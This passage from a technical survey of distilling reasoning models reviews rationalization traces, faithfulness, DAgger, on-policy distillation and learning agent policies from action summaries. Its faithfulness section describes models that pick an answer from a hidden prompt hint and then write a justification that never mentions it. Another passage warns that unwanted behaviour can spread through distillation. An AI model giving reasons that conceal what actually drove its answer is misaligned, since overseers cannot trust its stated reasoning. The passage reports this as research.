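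The shorter length of the answer-shown traces didn't cause the loss in accuracy. The researchers cut each answer-hidden trace to the length of its answer-shown counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and a student trained on these shortened traces scored 95.0%. At test time, the student trained on answer-shown traces wrote longer replies than the other student and reached no answer within the limit on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4%. But it also scored 9.5 points lower on the problems that both students answered, so failing to finish explains only part of the loss.

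#### Which traces do the harm

The researchers next divided the 935 answer-shown traces into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that stated it later or not at all, and trained a student on each group. Because the early group might have contained a different kind of problem, the researchers also trained students on the answer-hidden traces for the same two sets of problems.

| MATH-500 score, one training run | Answer-hidden traces | Answer-shown traces | Loss |
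|---|---|---|---|
| Problems whose answer-shown trace states the answer early | 94.0% | 64.2% | 29.8 points |
| All other problems | 94.8% | 86.2% | 8.6 points |

The student's score fell 21.2 points more when the traces gave the answer early, and the difference averaged 16.9 points over three training runs. Deleting the one line that first stated the answer from each of these traces, usually about 1.4% of the text, raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8% and recovered 83% of the loss.

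The increase in a model's answer-first rate when it sees the answer also predicts how much its traces will harm a student, with a correlation of 0.96 across eight models. One DeepSeek model's rate hardly changed, and its student lost only 1.2 points. Qwen3-8B lost 14.8 and 10.2 points when trained on traces from models of two other families. The result was less stable for a 1.7-billion-parameter student, which lost 16.8 and 4.0 points in two runs and nothing in a third.

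#### Multiple-choice questions and STaR

Lee and colleagues argue that multiple-choice tests showed no loss because choosing an option takes little derivation. This fits the gains on CommonsenseQA in *STaR* and the gains reported by Wadhwa and colleagues, whose teacher also saw the answer. But the students in the one-bit experiment trained on math traces and only took the multiple-choice tests afterwards. The result shows that bad math traces didn't hurt their general knowledge. The experiment didn't test training on reasons for multiple-choice answers written by a teacher that had seen the answer.

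STaR uses rationalization only for problems the model has failed, so rationalization also adds problems that would otherwise be missing from the student's training data. Lee and colleagues found that adding such examples lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. For a model that could already solve most of the problems, the extra coverage did not make up for the harm done by the rationalized examples.

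Yet Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI trained teachers that always saw the full solution, and students learned as much from these teachers' explanations as from R1's traces. The reason may be the teacher's reward, which penalized any text to which a student without the solution would have assigned low probability. This discourages the teacher from stating the answer at the start. The derive-first instruction has a similar effect, but only if the teacher follows it.

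### Expressions of doubt

Traces written with the answer in view also contain fewer expressions of doubt. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 a hundred problems that it usually got wrong. Without help, it wrote about 13,000 tokens per problem and used words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" 183 times. When shown a full solution with its reasoning, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used such words nine times.

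Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 of its own correct replies. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when it had written the replies alone, and to 20.2% when it had written them while looking at a solution. They attribute the larger drop to the lack of expressions of uncertainty in the second set of replies. Such expressions let a model notice that it may be on the wrong path and try something else.

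That seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that removing words such as "wait" lowered scores by only about three points. But those traces still contained the detours and checks that the words had introduced, while a model given the solution doesn't need detours. The words may matter less than the exploration that usually comes with them. Length could also contribute, since the solution-guided replies were about a sixth as long and Kim and colleagues didn't control for this in the comparison. Lee and colleagues' length control makes that less likely, but their traces differed much less in length.

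The amount of help matters too. When the model was given only the final write-up of a solution, without the reasoning behind it, it got 78% of the hundred problems right, up from 30%. It still wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem and used words of doubt 160 times. A developer might therefore be able to help a teacher with hard problems while preserving the teacher's exploratory style, although Kim and colleagues didn't fine-tune a student on those replies.

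### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that determined the answer. Rationalization produces unfaithful examples by design, because the hint determines the answer and the training example leaves the hint out. But a teacher's reasons can be unfaithful even when nobody has deliberately shown it the answer.

Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reflects how they choose their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), as did Anthropic in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Lee and colleagues' summary of this work, a model may use a hint in its prompt to choose an answer and never mention the hint in its reasoning. For example, if a chemistry question includes a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, the model might choose B because of the remark but write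 a paragraph of chemistry to justify it. If B is right, the example passes every filter that checks only the answer, and a student model trained on it learns to connect the chemistry with B, even though the teacher chose B because of the remark.

More recent experiments check whether a trace is a valid derivation of the answer, which is easier to measure than faithfulness but not the same. A valid derivation may have played no part in the model's choice, and a model that writes an invalid one may still have computed the answer properly inside the network. Puduppully and colleagues found that a model trained only on valid traces still sometimes wrote invalid ones. Nearly all its correct answers to familiar problems came with valid traces, but 31.6% of its correct answers to the hardest problems came with invalid ones. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic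 but failed because a step used the wrong quantity. A step fails the check even if the wrong quantity happens to have the right value.

In the maze experiments, too, correct answers were less likely to have valid traces as the problems became harder. After reinforcement learning, one of Valmeekam and colleagues' models solved 89.1% of mazes, up from 56.2%, but the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model's traces stayed valid. Many current teachers learned to reason from rewards for correct answers, so a teacher may get better at a task while its traces become a worse guide to how to do it.

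People also can't tell from reading a trace how useful it will be to a student model. Bhambri and colleagues asked four groups of 25 people to rate traces on a five-point scale, with each group rating one kind. R1's own traces scored lowest for interpretability, averaging 3.39, and highest for mental effort, averaging 4.59. Short traces written by a program were the easiest to follow. But for all but one of the student models tested, R1's traces gave the highest accuracy and the program's traces the lowest. The ratings measure how convincing a trace seems, which isn't evidence that it shows how a model reached its answer.

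An unfaithful rationale does less harm in mathematics, where any valid derivation is enough, than in tasks where the student is meant to learn the teacher's own judgement. Explanations written after an agent has acted may be unfaithful, and so may reasons that a model reconstructs from human advice.

### How the findings fit together

A student may learn a way of working from a long trace, such as trying an approach, checking it and changing course, which would reconcile many of these results. Errors in individual steps do little harm if the trace still shows the way of working, so traces with wrong final answers can be good training data. A trace that starts from a known answer has no search in it, and a student that imitates it learns not to search. This would explain why a few wrong numbers harmed Li and colleagues' student so little, and why fully correct traces harmed Lee and colleagues'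 student so much.

Missing search doesn't explain why deleting one line recovered 83% of the loss in the one-bit experiment, since deleting a line can't add search to a trace. Most of those traces probably did contain usable working, and the main problem was that they stated the answer too early. During training, the student predicts the rest of the trace with the answer already in context, so it learns to write working that depends on having the answer. At test time it has to guess the answer first, and the working then builds on the guess.

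The maze results are a more serious difficulty. A swapped trace shows a search through the wrong maze, so a model can't learn from it how to search the maze it is given. Yet the model trained on swapped traces did better than the one trained on correct traces. Wadhwa and colleagues' student models also improved without any search at test time, since they answered before giving their reasons. Traces must therefore help in more than one way. They can shape how a student model represents a problem, give it room to compute, and hold intermediate results that later steps need. Only the last clearly requires the trace to be about the right problem, and it matters most when the problem is long.

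None of these experiments varied both the correctness of a trace and whether its writer knew the answer while keeping the student and problems the same. It is therefore unclear whether a student would learn more from an honest attempt that fails or from a correct argument written backwards from the answer.

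## Training on the student's own attempts with teacher feedback

A student can train on thousands of correct traces and still fail, because none of them shows what to do after a mistake. In the ticket problem, every correct trace gives a child's price as 6 euros. If the student writes "A child pays 12", it has to continue from a line unlike anything in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from that data. Thinking Machines compare copying to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions a novice rarely reaches.

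### Compounding error

Suppose a student picks a wrong action 1% of the time in the situations its teacher gets into, and a task takes 100 steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the student would average one mistake per task. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that the expected number can be as high as ε*T*², where ε is the error rate and *T* is the number of steps. In this example ε*T*² is 100, so the bound allows the student to get every step wrong.

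Real tasks usually produce fewer mistakes than the bound allows, but mistakes can still grow faster than the length of the task. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a student predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In a simple version, the student should keep writing the same bit. After one slip, it writes the wrong bit until a second slip switches it back. At a 1% error rate, the formula for this example gives about 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100, so a task ten times as long has about 55 times as many mistakes.

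Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains to copy its actions.
2. The student performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. For every situation the student reached, the teacher gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The student trains again on all the data collected so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

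The student's total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most about *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 1, the bound for the 100-step task falls from 100 mistakes to about one. If mistakes are irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for copying. The comparison also slightly favours DAgger, because its ε is the error rate in situations the student itself reaches, where the right action may be harder to learn.

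Foster, Block and Misra later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that a copying student's mistakes don't have to grow quadratically. They studied students trained with the logarithmic loss, which is also the SFT loss. In simplified form, their argument is based on counting whole demonstrations instead of single steps. If each of a thousand wrong rules departs from the teacher somewhere in 10% of demonstrations, 94 demonstrations are enough to rule them all out with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the adviser example. This holds whether a demonstration has ten steps or a thousand. A student that departs from the teacher in at most 10% of runs gets at most 10% of all steps wrong, so its mistakes grow at most in proportion to *T*.

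This result holds if the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly, and the same parameters govern every step. Consulting the teacher during training then can't improve on copying in general. Language models do use the same parameters at every step, but the other two conditions are doubtful for distillation. A teacher normally picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, and Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for such teachers unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A small student also usually can't represent a large teacher exactly. For that case, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that the loss from next-token training can grow with length in the worst case. It leaves open whether access to the teacher during training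 would help.

In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, copying got no worse as tasks became longer. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear. The risk of compounding error therefore depends on the task.

### Traces beyond the student's reach

A teacher's traces can also be too hard for the student to imitate. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained students of different sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 math problems. Some students learned from the long, exploratory traces of a reasoning model, and others from the short solutions of an ordinary model of the same size. A separate comparison used solutions from teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average score on five math tests.

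| Qwen2.5 student | Long traces | Short traces | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| 3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| 7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| 32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short traces than from long ones, which Li, Yue and colleagues call the small-model learnability gap. The smaller teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and its advantage at 1.5 billion was less than a point. A lack of background knowledge may be part of the cause, along with size, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialized in math had a much smaller gap between long and short traces. The training set had only 7,500 problems, so the experiment doesn't show that small models could never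 learn from long traces.

The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9% when trained on a mixture of one part long traces and four parts short ones, which was higher than its score with either kind alone.

Another option is to rewrite the teacher's traces for a particular student. In *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this. The rewriter's reward is higher when the student assigns the new text a high probability, and when the student's predictions of the answer stay close to its predictions given the original trace. The reward is zero if the new text still contains an abandoned line of reasoning. The first part of this reward resembles the one Cetin and colleagues gave their teachers for explaining solutions.

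The researchers rewrote only the traces with abandoned steps, 8,819 out of 30,000. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the revised set averaged 54.2% in math, compared with 51.8% after training on the original traces. On two general tests it averaged 71.1%, compared with 56.3% after training on the originals and 70.0% before training on either set. Most of the difference on the general tests was therefore due to forgetting caused by the original traces. Abandoned attempts seem to have hurt these students. Other experiments suggest that search is a valuable part of long traces, but a model needs some ability to follow an abandoned attempt before it can learn from it.

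### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher scores every token in it. This addresses both problems, because the training text is text the student can produce and it includes the student's mistakes. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely, and the updated student then writes new attempts.

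Suppose the student has written "A child pays" in the ticket problem. The table shows invented probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 0.20 | 0.60 | log 3 ≈ +1.10 |
| "half" | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| "12" | 0.50 | 0.05 | log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 |

If the student writes "6", training reinforces it. If it writes "12", training pushes that token down about twice as hard. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the average score is −0.89, which is exactly minus the reverse KL divergence between the two models at this point. Raising the average score is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL over the student's own attempts:

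$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[\, \sum_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \right]$$

The method borrows DAgger's idea of querying the teacher about situations the student reaches, but DAgger's teacher supplies the right action, while this teacher only scores the student's choice. If the student never wrote "6", that token would never receive a score, however much probability the teacher gave it. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tune the student on ordinary traces, which can teach it to write tokens it otherwise wouldn't, and then use on-policy distillation to choose among them.

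### Costs and results

In their main experiment, Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 400,000 reasoning traces, which brought its score on the 2024 AIME to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from their fine-tuning runs, they estimated that fine-tuning alone would need about two million traces to reach the same score.

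On that estimate, on-policy distillation took a ninth of the compute if the traces already existed, and about a thirtieth if a teacher had to write them. Nobody ran the two-million-trace comparison, so these savings are approximate. The calculation also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the actual teacher was the finished Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better.

The Qwen team, whose results Thinking Machines set out to replicate, compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning from a similar starting point. Reinforcement learning reached 67.6% on the same test after 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours.

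Thinking Machines also tested how quickly distillation could reproduce what reinforcement learning had taught. They trained a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. They think most of the effort in reinforcement learning goes into finding a good strategy, and that a student can learn the strategy without repeating the search.

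A student can also learn from an earlier version of itself. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. They then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose further, to 41%.

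### When the teacher's scores mislead

The method assumes that the teacher gives good guidance on text it would never have written. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the guidance gets steadily worse as the student's attempt gets longer, which limits how long the student's reasoning can usefully be. A stronger teacher doesn't always solve this. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that when teacher and student differ too much, the teacher's scores can become harmful noise. The course of training could be predicted from whether those scores distinguished the student's correct attempts from its incorrect ones. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) cites similar failures in other work.

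*Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) shows that the teacher's poor feedback to agents isn't only due to compounding error, where the student's mistakes lead the teacher into unfamiliar territory. The researchers let the teacher take over late in the student's runs, from states where the two models disagreed most. In every environment, the teacher did better than the student had done from the same states. It could still finish the task, but its token-by-token scores didn't reflect that ability.

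One reason may be that each score concerns only the next token. A token can look reasonable and still lead to a bad continuation, and Thinking Machines' version doesn't penalize it for what follows. Thinking Machines reports that including later scores didn't improve its results. But *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) gives a two-step problem in which ignoring later scores leads to an average reward of 1/3, while counting them leads to 2/5.

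### Teachers with extra information

The teacher can be a larger model, or it can be the student itself with extra information in its prompt, such as the correct solution, an error message from a failed program or a critique of the attempt. Researchers call this privileged information because the student won't have it after training.

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, used it to learn from agents that show their actions but hide their reasoning. They took successful runs by a DeepSeek model and gave the teacher the list of tools it had called, with or without the details of each call, or a short hint summarizing the run. In their on-policy method, the student attempts the task without this information and trains to maximize

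$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid s, I)\big)$$

where *R* is the reward for the task, *s* is everything the student has seen so far, *I* is the extra information and β sets how much agreement with the informed teacher counts. The same parameters produce both distributions, but training treats the teacher's as fixed.

The other method, π-Distill, has the informed teacher make the attempts. The teacher is rewarded for success and penalized for actions the student would be unlikely to take, and the student learns from the results. The two train together because a model isn't automatically able to use the extra information. On simulated customer service and travel planning, π-Distill did better than the usual approach of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even when that approach had access to the DeepSeek model's full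 reasoning. The on-policy method did so only in some cases.

Feedback from an informed teacher can still make the student worse. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can happen when the student takes a small step towards a better teacher by minimizing reverse KL. Their proof uses a choice between three actions, which the invented numbers below illustrate.

| Action (reward) | Teacher | Student before | Student after a small step |
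|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (1) | 55% | 5% | 8.8% |
| Mediocre (0.5) | 1% | 85% | 75.2% |
| Bad (0) | 44% | 10% | 16.0% |
| Average reward | 0.555 | 0.475 | 0.464 |

The teacher almost never takes the mediocre action, so the step moves probability away from it, and more of that probability goes to the bad action than to the excellent one. A student trained until it matched this teacher would perform better. But when the teacher is the student with extra information, the teacher changes as the student does, so there is no fixed target.

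Agrawal and colleagues instead have the teacher suggest a next token at each point in the student's attempt, and train the student to predict it. This is closer to DAgger and works even if the teacher's probabilities are hidden. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a small step of this kind towards a better teacher always improves the student. In their experiments on science, code and hard math problems, the method outperformed those that minimize reverse KL or a related divergence.

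A teacher that has seen the solution may also favor shortcuts. Kim and colleagues found that a model reasoned worse after training to imitate replies it had written with access to the solution. Having the student write the attempts avoids this direct copying, but the teacher's scores could still reward skipping steps that only someone who knew the answer could skip.

### What carries over to new problems

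Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, changed one condition at a time to test whether on-policy distillation teaches more than the training problems. They first varied the problems' difficulty. A teacher wrote four solutions to each problem in a large math collection. One student trained on 25,000 problems that the teacher had solved all four times, another on 25,000 that it had never solved, and a third on 25,000 chosen at random. All three finished with nearly the same accuracy on six math tests, and this held for each pair of models tested.

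Rejection sampling would have discarded every problem in the second set. On-policy distillation can use them because a teacher that can't finish a problem can still distinguish a sensible next step from a poor one. Li, Kong and colleagues conclude that the student learns the teacher's way of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems. Even grade-school problems produced over 80% of the improvement from a varied set. Leaving out the problems that the student already solved every time added only about half a point.

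The relationship between teacher and student mattered much more. Li, Kong and colleagues call a pair same-origin if both come from the same trained model, usually because the teacher is a copy of the student with further reinforcement learning, and cross-origin if they come from different models. The researchers trained students only on short math problems in English, then tested them on Chinese problems and on long problems made by chaining several together. Students with a same-origin teacher came close to the teacher's level on both. Cross-origin teachers helped less, even when they were stronger. A 14-billion-parameter cross-origin teacher was clearly better at math than a 7-billion-parameter same-origin one, but its student ended up much weaker than the same-origin teacher's student and barely improved on the long problems.

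After training on math prompts alone, the same-origin students also approached their teachers' level in programming, and training on code or science prompts improved their math. When a teacher called JustRL scored a student's attempts only at science questions and instruction-following tasks, the student's average on five math tests rose from 8.8% to 17.5%, not far below JustRL's own 19.3%. With cross-origin teachers, students trained on math prompts improved much less at programming than students trained on code. However, one cross-origin pair's gains did extend to Chinese and long problems, though hardly to code.

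Weaknesses spread in the same way. JustRL is worse at science than the student it taught, and training on either math or science prompts lowered the student's science score. This is a problem for developers who combine several specialist teachers and send each prompt to the relevant one. Li, Kong and colleagues found that the student's scores in every subject moved towards those of whichever teacher handled more prompts. They warn that unwanted behavior could spread into areas that nobody is monitoring, much as traits spread between related models in subliminal learning.

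To see why origin matters, the researchers compared the 16 most likely next tokens for teacher and student. The overlap started larger for same-origin pairs and grew during training. For cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or shrank, even though training minimized the same loss. A same-origin student seems to move towards the teacher's whole token-level policy, while a cross-origin student mainly learns to match it on the training prompts.

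Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Prompt Count* that a same-origin student learned to behave like its teacher through different parameter changes. The median similarity between the student's parameter changes and the teacher's was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For changes in their predictions, the median similarity was 0.86.

### Limits of the transfer

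Wang, Lyu and colleagues also found that the choice of prompts can matter a great deal. With one pair of models, four well-chosen prompts worked as well as 3,840 from another source, because the student writes a fresh attempt each time. But training on some single programming prompts made a student worse at programming than before. The researchers also tested one student with two same-origin teachers, one trained on math and one on code. With the math teacher, the student scored 46.5% in math after training on 48 math prompts and 30.9% after 48 code prompts. With the code teacher, code prompts gave the better math score, 34.1% against 24.8%. So a shared origin doesn't make every kind of prompt equally useful, at least when there are only a few dozen.

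In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that distillation can make a model worse at hard problems. They used reinforcement learning to train three specialist teachers from Qwen3-8B, each on a different set of math problems, then distilled each teacher back into the original model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on two easier tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, but scored 8.6 points below the original model on harder competition problems.

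This contradicts Li, Kong and colleagues less sharply than it seems to. The specialist teachers had lost even more on the hard problems, 11.4 points on average, so their students were again moving towards the teacher. The grouping of tests also exaggerates the contrast. A test counted as familiar only if all three teachers kept more than 97% of the original model's score, so on every unfamiliar test at least one teacher had lost 3% or more of that score.

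Two other results are harder to dismiss. When the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which is better at competition problems, the students still fell 3 points below the original model on the hard tests. Li, Kong and colleagues would also expect narrow learning there, because the pair is cross-origin. But Wang, Zhou and colleagues found a shortfall in a same-origin pair too. They trained a tiny model on artificial problems with up to 10 operations, then used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations to turn it into a teacher. A student distilled from this teacher on the 11 to 14 operation problems gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement on them, but only 76% to 86% of its improvement on problems with 15 to 17 operations, so the student learned something less general than the teacher had.

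Skills that a student learns separately may also fail to combine. After learning from one teacher for code and another for long documents, a student improved at both, but its score on programming questions about long documents stayed at 44%. The two teachers scored 50% and 58%.

More varied training data fixed much of the problem. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues replaced a tenth of the grade-school problems with problems from a broader collection, the student of Qwen3-32B beat the original model on all five math tests. They also mixed in programming prompts, with the original model as the teacher, to preserve the student's existing abilities. This raised the 2025 AIME score of one specialist's student from 60.8% to 67.5%, above the original model's 65.8%, but lowered the student's grade-school math score by 0.2 points.

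## Learning an agent's policy from its actions and short reasons

An agent works on a task over many steps, and its policy is how it chooses each next action. Companies that sell the strongest agents usually show customers at most a summary of the reasoning behind those actions, but customers can see what the agent does.

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested how much of a teacher's policy a student can learn from those actions. Their students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 32 billion parameters, which already reasoned well about single questions but did poorly on long tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues, who attribute such failures more to poor execution than to poor reasoning. If that is right, a student may only need to learn what to do, and can supply the reasoning itself.

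### Three training targets

In each turn, the teacher writes its reasoning in a marked block and then gives an action. Kopiczko and colleagues turned the same runs into three kinds of training example.

| Training target | Inside the reasoning block | After the block | What the loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | The teacher's reasoning | The action | Reasoning and action |
| Action only | Nothing | The action | Action |
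| CoT-proxy | Nothing | A short summary of the reasoning, then the action | Summary and action |

The teacher wrote the summaries afterwards, each at most two sentences long. It was given only its reasoning for that turn, not the action, so it couldn't produce a justification to fit the action. In one set of tasks, the summaries averaged 26 tokens, compared with 124 for the full reasoning.

All the students reasoned at test time, whatever their training target. The program opened the reasoning block, and the student filled it with its own text before acting. A student trained on actions therefore had to use what it had learned in a format it hadn't trained on. Kopiczko and colleagues call this cross-format transfer. Chua and colleagues had already seen harmful behavior carry over this way.

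Training on an empty reasoning block could easily teach a student to stop reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models on chemistry answers that came without traces. When the loss included the empty block, Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning entirely on chemistry questions, although its chemistry score kept rising. On grade-school math problems, it reasoned only 60% of the time, and its accuracy was 80% overall but 98% when it reasoned. Leaving the empty block out of the loss preserved much more of the reasoning in three of the four models. The fourth, Olmo-3-7B, still often produced incomplete traces. Kopiczko and colleagues also leave the block out of the loss, so the student learns what to do after an empty block without learning to produce one.

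### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Training on a new task can damage abilities the student already has. To limit this, Kopiczko and colleagues had the original student write 1,000 replies to math, chat and instruction-following prompts. Each training update then mixed 17 of the teacher's runs with 3 of these saved replies, and minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{runs}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid h)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{replies}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{init}} \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

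In this loss, *y* is a token and *h* is the text before it. The first 𝔼 is an average over the tokens that count in the teacher's runs, and the second is an average over the tokens in the saved replies. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second, the replay term, grows as the student's predictions on the saved replies move away from those of the original model, *p*<sub>init</sub>. Neither term uses the teacher's probabilities, so the method also works with a closed teacher.

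Training on full traces lowered the 4B student's score on the 2025 AIME from 74.7% to 68.9% without the replay term, but only to 74.2% with it. The replay term helped the action-only student less, raising its score from 71.1% to 71.7%.

The saved replies have to come from outside the agent tasks. When the researchers replaced them with the original student's attempts at those tasks, the action-only student learned nothing and the CoT-proxy student gained only one point, because the replay term preserved the policy that training was supposed to change.

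### Results

Kopiczko and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated everyday apps for a user, for instance to find which artists appear most often in the user's playlists. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent fixes real problems reported in software projects. The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, solved 60.7% of the AppWorld tasks and 69.3% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. The table shows the students' success on new tasks, averaged over three runs.

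| Training target | 4B, AppWorld | 4B, SWE-bench | 32B, AppWorld | 32B, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 7.3% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| Action only | 17.9% | 5.5% | 25.4% | 14.3% |
| Full trace | 29.2% | 3.9% | 27.8% | 21.1% |
| CoT-proxy | 34.5% | 15.1% | 29.8% | 21.7% |

Training on actions alone significantly improved the student in all four columns. Adding summaries produced a further significant improvement in every column except the 32B student on AppWorld. Summaries also gave higher averages than full traces in all four columns, but the difference was significant only for the 4B student on SWE-bench, so the five-point lead on AppWorld could be due to chance.

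Training on full traces, which include the reasoning, worked significantly better than training on actions alone in two cases: the 4B student on AppWorld and the 32B student on SWE-bench.

Some of what the students learned may have been to keep working longer. The original 4B student averaged 10 turns per SWE-bench task, while the teacher averaged 44 and the action-only student 58.

The researchers then used a closed teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 89.3% of the AppWorld tasks. OpenAI's service returns summaries of Luna's hidden reasoning, and the researchers used these unchanged. On AppWorld, adding the summaries to Luna's actions raised the 4B student's score from 35.1% to 48.2% and the 32B student's from 44.4% to 59.1%. On SWE-bench, where the researchers used many more of Luna's runs and trained each student once, the summaries raised the 4B student's score from 18.0% to 27.8%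 and the 32B student's from 27.8% to 35.2%. The 4B student learned at least as much about AppWorld from Luna's actions alone as from the weaker teacher's full reasoning, so a better teacher can make up for hidden reasoning.

### What makes a summary useful

Kopiczko and colleagues trained more copies of the 4B student on AppWorld, changing only the summaries.

| Text added to the actions | Success |
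|---|---|
| None (action only) | 17.9% |
| The teacher's summary, after the empty block | 34.5% |
| The same summary, inside the reasoning block | 23.4% |
| Summaries shuffled between turns | 23.0% |
| Summaries of the same reasoning by Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.9% |
| Summaries of the same reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B | 27.6% |
| Explanations written without seeing the reasoning | 29.0% |

Placing the summary inside the reasoning block, rather than after an empty one, removed most of the benefit. With Luna's summaries, the same change lowered success from 48.2% to 33.9%. Inside the block, a summary shows the student how to reason at test time, and a sentence or two may be too little for a hard step. After an empty block, the summary can influence the choice of action without replacing the student's own reasoning.

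The summary also has to match the action. When the summaries were shuffled, so that the student received a well-written summary of a different decision, success on AppWorld was only five points higher than with actions alone, and success on SWE-bench was lower, at 3.7% compared with 5.5%. Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling the words within a rationale did no harm when the rationale came after the answer, but those rationales still had the right words for each question.

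For the last row of the table, a model wrote a reason for each of the teacher's actions, given the task, the latest result and the action. These post-hoc rationales recovered two thirds of the benefit of real summaries. A capable model can probably work out the reasons for many good actions from the situation. The remaining third may come from information that only the teacher's reasoning contained, such as which option it had ruled out.

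Some explanatory text hurts performance. Agents often write a visible sentence or two around an action, and the researchers had removed this text from every example. When they kept it, the action-only student's score fell to 4.6%, below the original model's, and the CoT-proxy student's fell to 24.6%. The reason is unclear, since these sentences often explain the next step much as a summary does. Someone who trains on a closed agent's unedited replies could therefore wrongly conclude that a student can't learn from the agent's actions.

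### Whose reasoning the student uses

Only the students trained on full traces picked up the teacher's writing style. In the first two turns of each AppWorld task, the full-trace student opened 85% of its reasoning blocks with "The user", as the teacher usually did. The original, action-only and CoT-proxy students never opened a block that way. "Wait" appeared in 98% of the original student's blocks, 90% of the action-only student's and 77% of the CoT-proxy student's, but only 5% of the full-trace student's.

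But training on summaries did change how much the student reasoned. The original student's median reasoning block was 541 tokens long, while the CoT-proxy student's was 49, shorter than the teacher's 66. On the first turn of a task, where an agent has to plan, the CoT-proxy student's median was much longer, between about 1,000 and 2,400 tokens depending on the run, compared with under 200 for the full-trace student. The summaries seem to have taught it to act quickly once it had a plan.

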